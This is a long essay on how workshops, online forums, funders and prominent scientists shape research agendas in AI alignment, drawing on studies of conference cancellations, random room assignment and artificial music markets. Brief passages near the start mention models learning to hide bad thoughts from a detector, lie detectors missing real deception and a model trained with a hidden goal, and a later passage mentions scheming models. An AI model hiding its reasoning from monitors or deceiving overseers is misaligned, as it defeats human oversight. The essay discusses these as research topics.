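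A commenter objected that full understanding is impossible because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. They added that if ambitious researchers settle for good partial explanations, their work is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic kind. Another reader defended the ambitious side by arguing that if developers train a model until a simple detector stops flagging bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them. Deeper understanding, the reader said, might let developers correct the cause instead. The Google DeepMind team had given a similar warning about its own approach, noting that a lie detector catching only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception.

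The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to measure. The Google DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* recommends increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is complete. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests. One kind of test might satisfy both sides. In an experiment that the team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. This measures understanding directly, and the colleagues' answers can be checked because the researchers who trained the model know the goal.

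### Whether staging the debate keeps the question open

A public debate lets newcomers hear both positions, which is useful if their employer or supervisor favours one. It also lowers the risk of the kind of closure that Selbst and colleagues worried about in fairness research, because people who have heard two definitions of success will probably notice if a field quietly adopts one of them.

But this debate had already been going on online for seven months before the workshop. The organisers also had a practical reason to feature it. ICML judges workshop proposals partly on novelty and suggests that schedules "encourage lively debates", so a series in its third edition needed to offer something new.

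Discussion alone also leaves researchers' incentives unchanged. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, few people want to use a stricter test if it makes their results look no better than earlier ones. The author wanted the field to value rigour more, which workshop organisers can encourage through reviewing instructions and prizes. To some extent they had already done so. Judging by their titles, three of the five papers honoured in 2024 were about testing or measuring existing methods.

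A debate with two sides can narrow an agenda too. The most prominent statements of both positions came from people at large AI companies, and both started from mechanistic interpretability. The NLP tradition has other interests that fit neither side, such as using linguistics to analyse models.

Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability also have their own meeting. In April 2026 PrincInt held its second workshop on physics and AI safety, a week of talks organised around a programme called Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability. According to *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, the programme aims for statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it might fail. If the general workshops turned towards practical work, this group would still have an audience. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability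 occupied the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time researchers, so a few employers changing direction could matter more than any panel.

### What newer workshops decide in advance

Two other alignment topics had their second workshops at ICML in 2026. Lisa Soder and Kevin Wei proposed the one on technical AI governance, which covers technical work that helps people govern AI, such as evaluations, safeguards and controls on access to models. It first met at ICML in 2025. Its organisers wrote in the abstract on ICML's site that the field lacked a consistent, dedicated venue. The organisers of a new workshop on forecasting said the same of their subject that year, so this is evidently a standard argument for a workshop, which makes it weak evidence that the field is short of venues.

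Nine people organised the workshop on pluralistic alignment, which is about aligning AI with the conflicting values of different groups. They opened their call for papers by claiming that current methods had proved insufficient for this, and proposed borrowing from the ways societies govern themselves and reach consensus. A researcher who thinks existing methods could represent diverse values with better data would still fit the topic, but would have to argue against that claim.

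| Workshop | What the call decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2024 | The goal is to reverse engineer a network's algorithms | Which tests to use, and whether circuits and features are the right concepts |
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2025 | Papers should use internal states to understand networks | The method, and how complete the understanding should be |
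| Actionable interpretability, 2025 | Interpretability should have practical uses | Which methods to use, and whether they beat the alternatives |
| Technical AI governance, 2026 | Technical work should support governance | Which rules or institutions it should support |
| Pluralistic alignment, 2026 | Current methods do not capture the range of human values | How to combine values that conflict |

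Unlike the robustness contests of 2017, none of these calls committed its field to one dataset or score. That reduces the risk of early lock-in but makes results harder to compare. The governance call is the loosest because its field is defined by a purpose, which almost any method can serve. People who measure dangerous abilities and people who design access controls may have little to discuss beyond that shared purpose.

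Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals, has depended less on the large machine learning conferences. Some of its researchers met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory that attracted people with backgrounds in physics. Researchers in other subfields have encountered AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect, partly through talks at their own conferences, such as Kathleen Finlinson's at the London ControlConf. Such talks reach an audience from a different field, but the conference organizers decide how much time the topic gets.

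### Forums and funders in place of meetings

An online forum can do several of the things a workshop does. Authors announce a research direction, readers object within hours, and newcomers start with the best-known posts. LessWrong also has a counterpart to the best-paper prize, an annual review in which members score posts from the previous year. Because a year has passed, members can consider how well a post has held up, which a workshop's prize committee cannot do.

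Saphra and Wiegreffe's history illustrates a weakness of forums, which is that they mostly reach people who already know to visit them, whereas a workshop at a large conference puts strangers in the same building. For years the NLP researchers best able to correct the newcomers were not reading the posts. Because nobody had excluded them, perhaps neither side noticed the gap.

Funders influence the agenda earlier, by deciding who can afford to work on a topic. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), whose supporters include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, has been a main way into the field for people from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this money and energy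 encouraged NLP researchers to start calling their own work mechanistic. If so, funding did more to spread the name than the 2024 workshop, which came after many of these researchers had adopted it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that some people concerned about AI risk already doubted the value of mechanistic interpretability, and that the field could lose its generous resources if the wider alignment community agreed. They expected researchers with broader scientific reasons for studying neural networks to continue. A topic with workshops at general conferences is probably safer from such a change than one that depends on a few funders, because academics can keep meeting without the funders' approval.

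### Wentworth's critique of the alignment field

John Wentworth, a critic of AI control, thinks these institutions select for the wrong problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares the field to a drunk man who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's first explanation is selection. In his example, two new researchers each get a few months of funding. Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for another topic. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, produces some small results, and gets more funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

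The effect can be strong. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 choose an easier one, and funders renew grants only for those with results. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second have results, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easier one. The hard problem's share of these researchers falls from 50% to 14% in one round of grants. This would happen even if solving the hard problem were a hundred times as valuable, because the funders in this example don't consider value.

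Companies also select which ideas spread. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI lab consulting two safety thinkers, one who believes that racing to build powerful AI is incompatible with safety and one whose views leave some room for racing. The lab adopts the second thinker's view and spreads an even more convenient version of it among its staff.

The second explanation is psychological. A researcher who briefly confronts a hard problem and sees nowhere to start turns back to an easier one, then finds a reason for doing so. Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which in his view mostly attract ordinary science students who lack the technical knowledge to see where to start. He would recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc and have them form a largely separate community, helped by "more dedicated venues". He cites ILIAD as a meeting where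 people did make progress on hard problems.

Wentworth does not try to prove that the popular problems are the wrong ones, and refers readers to other essays for that. He concedes that under the selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. The model explains how a field could concentrate on easy problems regardless of their value, so the concentration is not evidence that the field has gone wrong.

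In LessWrong's review of posts from 2024, one reviewer gave the essay −4 points and wrote that much of what Wentworth criticised was sensible prioritisation, since effort on a problem nobody can make progress on is wasted. This reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical backgrounds of MATS scholars. Another reviewer gave it +4 and found the account of streetlighting and recruitment insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do valuable work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

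Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied that most work in many fields is poor, often because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that the amount of poor work mattered less than its popularity. He made a partial exception for interpretability, writing that the field might plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected the world to have.

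The Google DeepMind team's advice came a year later and addresses the opposite danger. Both Wentworth and the team believe that researchers easily convince themselves they are making progress. The team recommends setting a measurable task and a time limit, so Alice would stop after about two weeks. Wentworth wants people who can stay with a problem before there is anything to measure. Requiring a measurable task favours problems that already have one, while a community without such tasks has trouble telling a slow success from a failure.

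A separate venue would protect hard problems from reviewers who want quick results. It would also cut researchers off from some useful critics. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have already missed things by working apart from others who study the same subject. People at ILIAD were themselves divided over the essay that praised their conference.

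## Evidence on whether meetings cause what follows them

Nobody can observe how fairness research would have developed if Hardt and Barocas had not held their 2014 workshop, and the same problem applies to workshops on robustness and control. Researchers in other fields have partly overcome this problem, for instance by studying a conference that was cancelled because of a hurricane and by assigning scientists to rooms at random. None of them studied a machine learning workshop, but their results help show what effects meetings, early popularity and established names can have.

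### A hurricane and a missing conference

The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so researchers can tell who would have taken part. Without such an accident, they would have to compare the papers a conference accepted with those it rejected, and any difference might only show that the committee was good at picking papers.

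Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the cancellation to estimate how many collaborations conferences bring about. They identified 17,467 people listed in the 2009 to 2012 programmes of the APSA meeting or the Midwest Political Science Association's similar conference, held each April. They looked for papers that people from the same programme wrote together in later years, excluding pairs with a joint paper at that meeting.

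The Midwest meeting indicates what would probably have happened without the hurricane. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of participants who later wrote with another participant fell from 17% to 15% for the 2012 APSA meeting and rose from 14.5% to 14.9% for the Midwest meeting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a loss of 2.4 percentage points. This method assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the hurricane.

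The real estimate was also 2.4 points, or about 16% of the usual rate. The margin of error puts it between roughly 0.7 and 4.1 points, so the direction is more certain than the size. The absolute loss is small. A simple calculation puts it at 76 pairs of co-authors out of nearly 9 million possible pairs.

Collaboration fell most clearly among people at different institutions whose papers came under the same broad theme. Missing the meeting roughly halved a participant's chance of later writing with someone in that theme, although the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant among people who were certain to have attended. The chance of writing with someone from a different theme fell only slightly, and that change could be random. It may therefore be harder for a workshop to connect two disciplines, as the one that brought security researchers to NIPS in 2007 was meant to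 do, than to connect people who already share a topic.

The cancellation did not noticeably reduce how much people published. They seem to have found co-authors elsewhere, though the evidence is weak. But when people from the cancelled meeting published together, their articles appeared in journals ranked on average five places lower. Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences help academics find good partners outside their own institutions and circles.

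Job interviews normally take place alongside the APSA meeting, and the hurricane stopped those too, but Campos and colleagues found no sign that this explained their results. The figures may not apply to a young subfield, because the APSA meeting has about 4,200 people on its programme and covers a whole established discipline. A first workshop for 50 people on a new topic might have a much larger effect, or a smaller one if the attendees already know one another.

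In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2018), two of the same economists, de Leon and McQuillin, studied what happened to the papers. Their data covered 29,142 papers from the same eight meetings, although the main citation analysis used only a fifth of the Midwest papers. Within four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. They estimate that about 20% would have been cited if the meeting had taken place, so a presentation raised a paper's chance of being cited by about 39%.

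After two years, this effect was about 3 points in one comparison and 8 points in another that adjusted for differences between authors. Among closely matched papers, the effect was statistically significant only after the same adjustment. After four years, there was no clear effect on a paper's chance of reaching five citations. Conferences therefore seem to help some papers avoid being overlooked, but these results are not evidence that conferences can make a paper essential to cite in its field.

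A presentation can help a paper by advertising it or by helping the author improve and finish it. De Leon and McQuillin found more support for the second effect. Papers from the cancelled meeting were less likely to appear online in any form, and the cancellation reduced their citations by about the same proportion among people outside the conference as among people on its programme. The evidence of a benefit was clearest for authors who were not yet well known. Established authors' papers showed signs of an advertising effect, since the citations they lost were from others in the same session.

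### Rooms chosen at random

An experiment can test whether meetings lead to collaboration more directly than a storm can. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, worked with Harvard Medical School on a competition for up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The 402 researchers who came were each randomly assigned to one of four rooms for the evening.

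Each room held between 28 and 43 people. Half of them stood beside posters about their ideas for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everybody received a booklet with the posters and contact details of the participants from every room. Applications were due four weeks later, and each needed at least two applicants.

Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied together, compared with 33 (about 0.16%) of the 19,962 pairs who had attended on the same night but in different rooms. Sharing a room for 90 minutes thus raised the chance of a joint application by about 75%, so the booklet evidently did not make up for a missed conversation. The effect was roughly a third as large as that of working in the same hospital, and it was strongest for people in the same clinical area.

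The whole effect comes from about eight extra pairs, because about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together even if rooms had made no difference. With four fewer extra pairs, the estimated increase would have been about 35%. In the simplest analysis, the result is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most journals expect. The experiment also ended with the applications, so it does not show whether the new partners did good work.

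Both studies found that people with similar interests miss each other surprisingly often and that a meeting can bring them together. But Boudreau and colleagues found that being in the same room had an effect on collaboration, while Campos and colleagues found no effect from being in the same session. This may be because a session with four speakers and an audience gives people less chance to talk than an evening of posters. If so, the poster sessions and coffee breaks at a workshop could matter more for collaboration than the invited talks.

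### The same songs in eight separate markets

New collaborations can help a subfield form without giving any one idea an advantage. The urn model shows how a few early choices can give one idea an advantage, but it assumes that the competing framings are equally good. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested what happens when the options differ in quality and people can see what others have chosen.

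"Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market" describes an experiment in which 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands on a website. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The experiment therefore produced eight histories of the same market that could be compared, whereas fairness, robustness and control each have only one history.

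Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without download counts, where nobody could copy anybody else. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in a song's share between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third would have differences of 3, 9 and 6 percentage points, for an average of 6. If quality alone decided success, this average would be close to zero.

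They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then with the songs listed by popularity, which made other people's choices more conspicuous. In both runs, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the group without download counts. Success was also harder to predict in those worlds, and both effects were stronger in the second run. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

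In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers inverted the true popularity rankings of songs and showed the false rankings to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how such a recovery could happen. Even if many people pick whatever is most popular, a substantial number may choose what they think is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option can spread from a small minority.

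If research behaves like this, an early workshop could decide between two reasonable framings but would probably not make a very bad one succeed or an excellent one fail. Lock-in may be stronger in research than in the music market. Salganik and colleagues thought that social influence was weaker on their site than in real markets, where advertising and critics also matter, and their participants could not discuss the songs. A researcher who changes framing may also have to give up two years of work, while a listener loses nothing by trying another song. But lock-in may instead be weaker in research, because a test can show that a popular defence against adversarial examples fails, and there is no such test for a song.

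The experiment also helps explain why the histories of research fields can look inevitable. In any single world, participants appeared to agree about which songs were good, and someone who saw only that world would have found many reasons for the top song's success.

### Famous scientists and famous papers

Downloads provide little evidence about the influence of prestige, which in a young subfield often belongs to the people who organise the first meetings. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens when a field suddenly loses a prominent scientist. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They then used an algorithm that compares articles' words and subject labels to find work similar to these scientists' own, and counted each cluster of similar articles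 as a subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

After a star's death, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everybody else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. The growth came mainly from outsiders with little or no previous work in the subfield. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

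Few of the stars had formal power to keep rivals out. In their last five years, only three sat on committees that reviewed federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge someone so eminent. The increase was about 13% in subfields where the star had more citations than the median star. In the rest it was about 4%, which could be due to chance. Some evidence also suggests that fewer outsiders entered when the star's colleagues formed a close-knit group or held positions with influence over grants and publication.

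This suggests that a venue with the same speakers every year could discourage newcomers even if its organisers want to attract them. But a dominant organisation can also make entry easier, as Redwood has done in AI control. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, and a scientist's death is a much more drastic event than a change of programme committee.

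Their findings on research direction are more relevant to the question of framing. The newcomers drew on different and more recent literature, and most of the growth came from papers that cited nothing else in the subfield. Yet the newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's usual topics. This could mean that a field's problems outlast the people who made them prominent. However, the method partly produces this result, because an article on a very different problem would not have resembled the star's work closely enough to count as part of the subfield.

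Old papers can dominate a field, as people can. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, examines how fields change as they publish more papers each year. Chu and Evans grouped papers by subject and year and measured how unequally citations were distributed, from 0 if every paper had the same number to nearly 1 if one paper had them all. They also compared the ranking of the 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. In large fields, papers that were already famous received a disproportionate share of citations, the top of the ranking hardly changed, and new papers seldom disrupted existing work. Chu and Evans fear that large fields may be stuck with established ideas.

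This would support small dedicated venues if a field's size caused the fixed ranking, but large fields also tend to be older. A new field may try several approaches, settle on a productive one and grow because of it. Its age and early success would then explain both the number of papers and the fixed ranking. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they cannot rule this out. If age is the real cause, splitting a large field into smaller meetings would not make its researchers more open to new ideas.

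### Concentration on a few datasets

Fairness researchers rely heavily on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and researchers in other fields also concentrate on a few datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used records from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and found that the most popular 10% of language datasets and 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others in their field combined. *DataFinder* (2023), a project to recommend datasets to researchers, found that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers with a public dataset used at least one of that field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same dataset, KITTI.

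Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that researchers working on the same machine learning task had increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, many of which came from a few elite institutions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) links benchmarking to intellectual uniformity. In its account, the US government pushed AI research towards measurable tests in the late 1980s, after earlier funding had produced disappointing results. Benchmarks then made progress easy to see but gave researchers little reason to explore ideas that did not improve the score. This history suggests that a funder influenced the change more than any meeting did.

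Hardt defends benchmarks because he thinks shared tests drive progress. The history of robustness research partly supports this. A standard attack let researchers compare defences for image classifiers, while researchers working on language models still lack an equally clear test. When Hardt and his co-authors criticised the Adult dataset, they also offered other shared datasets to replace it.

These positions conflict less than they first appear to, because uniformity and progress can go together. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of programs that suggest films or products, finds the same pattern of a few dominant datasets and many rare ones. It credits the popular datasets with making models comparable and helping progress to accumulate. The disagreement is about what researchers would have discovered with other tests, and counting how often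 datasets are used cannot show that.

There is a little evidence on whether a venue can choose which datasets researchers adopt. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers from three conferences on educational data and found that they used 172 open datasets. One of these datasets had won a prize from the Educational Data Mining conference but appeared in only one paper. Several of the datasets that researchers reused came from competitions. This fits the history of robustness, where contests also helped to spread a shared test, but a handful of datasets in one field is too few to establish a rule.

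### How to test whether a venue fixes a framing

None of these studies tests the central question of whether a venue establishes how a field frames its problem. They count co-authors, citations, grant applications, downloads and datasets. A meeting could increase all of these without changing the framing, or change only the framing.

De Leon and McQuillin say that in the ideal test of a conference's effects, the conference would pick its papers at random. They cite a similar case, a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors that chose its participants by lot. To study framing, however, a researcher would have to randomise whole topics. General conferences such as ICML, which choose among competing workshop proposals, could do this by accepting the best proposals, rejecting the worst, and drawing lots among the rest.

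Each proposal contains a statement of the problem written before the draw. Five years later, readers who do not know which topics won could judge whether a sample of papers on each topic uses the definition, assumptions and tests in its proposal. If the topics that got a workshop stayed closer to their proposals than the others, the workshops must have helped to spread the organisers' framing. Some losing teams would hold their meeting elsewhere, so the analysis should group topics by the result of the draw, whatever their organisers did afterwards.

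The main difficulty is the number of topics. Suppose that the share of later papers using the proposal's framing varies between topics with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/10)² = 98 topics.

If three conferences each drew lots for ten proposals a year, they would need six or seven years to reach that number, plus five years to observe the results. Detecting a 20-point effect would require only about 25 topics in each group, which they could reach in two years.

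An easier study could again use the 2012 political science meeting that was cancelled because of the hurricane. Campos and colleagues tracked who wrote with whom, but the same people's later papers are also available. A researcher could check whether those who would have met in 2012 went on to use less similar terms, methods and data than those who attended in other years. This would show whether a meeting makes its participants' work more alike, but not whether a first meeting sets the course of a new field, because political science was already well established.

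Hackathons, which can attract hundreds of people, would allow something closer to the music experiment. The organisers of an AI control hackathon could randomly divide participants into eight groups and let each group see only its own earlier projects and scores. If all eight settled on much the same threat model, the likely cause would be the topic or the shared instructions. If they settled on different ones, the cause would be the early entries. To test the organisers' own influence, four groups could hear a keynote about scheming models and the other four a keynote about models that act only to score well on the current task. The experiment would take a weekend, but participants would not yet have careers, software or reputations tied to their choice, so it would probably underestimate how hard a framing is to change later.
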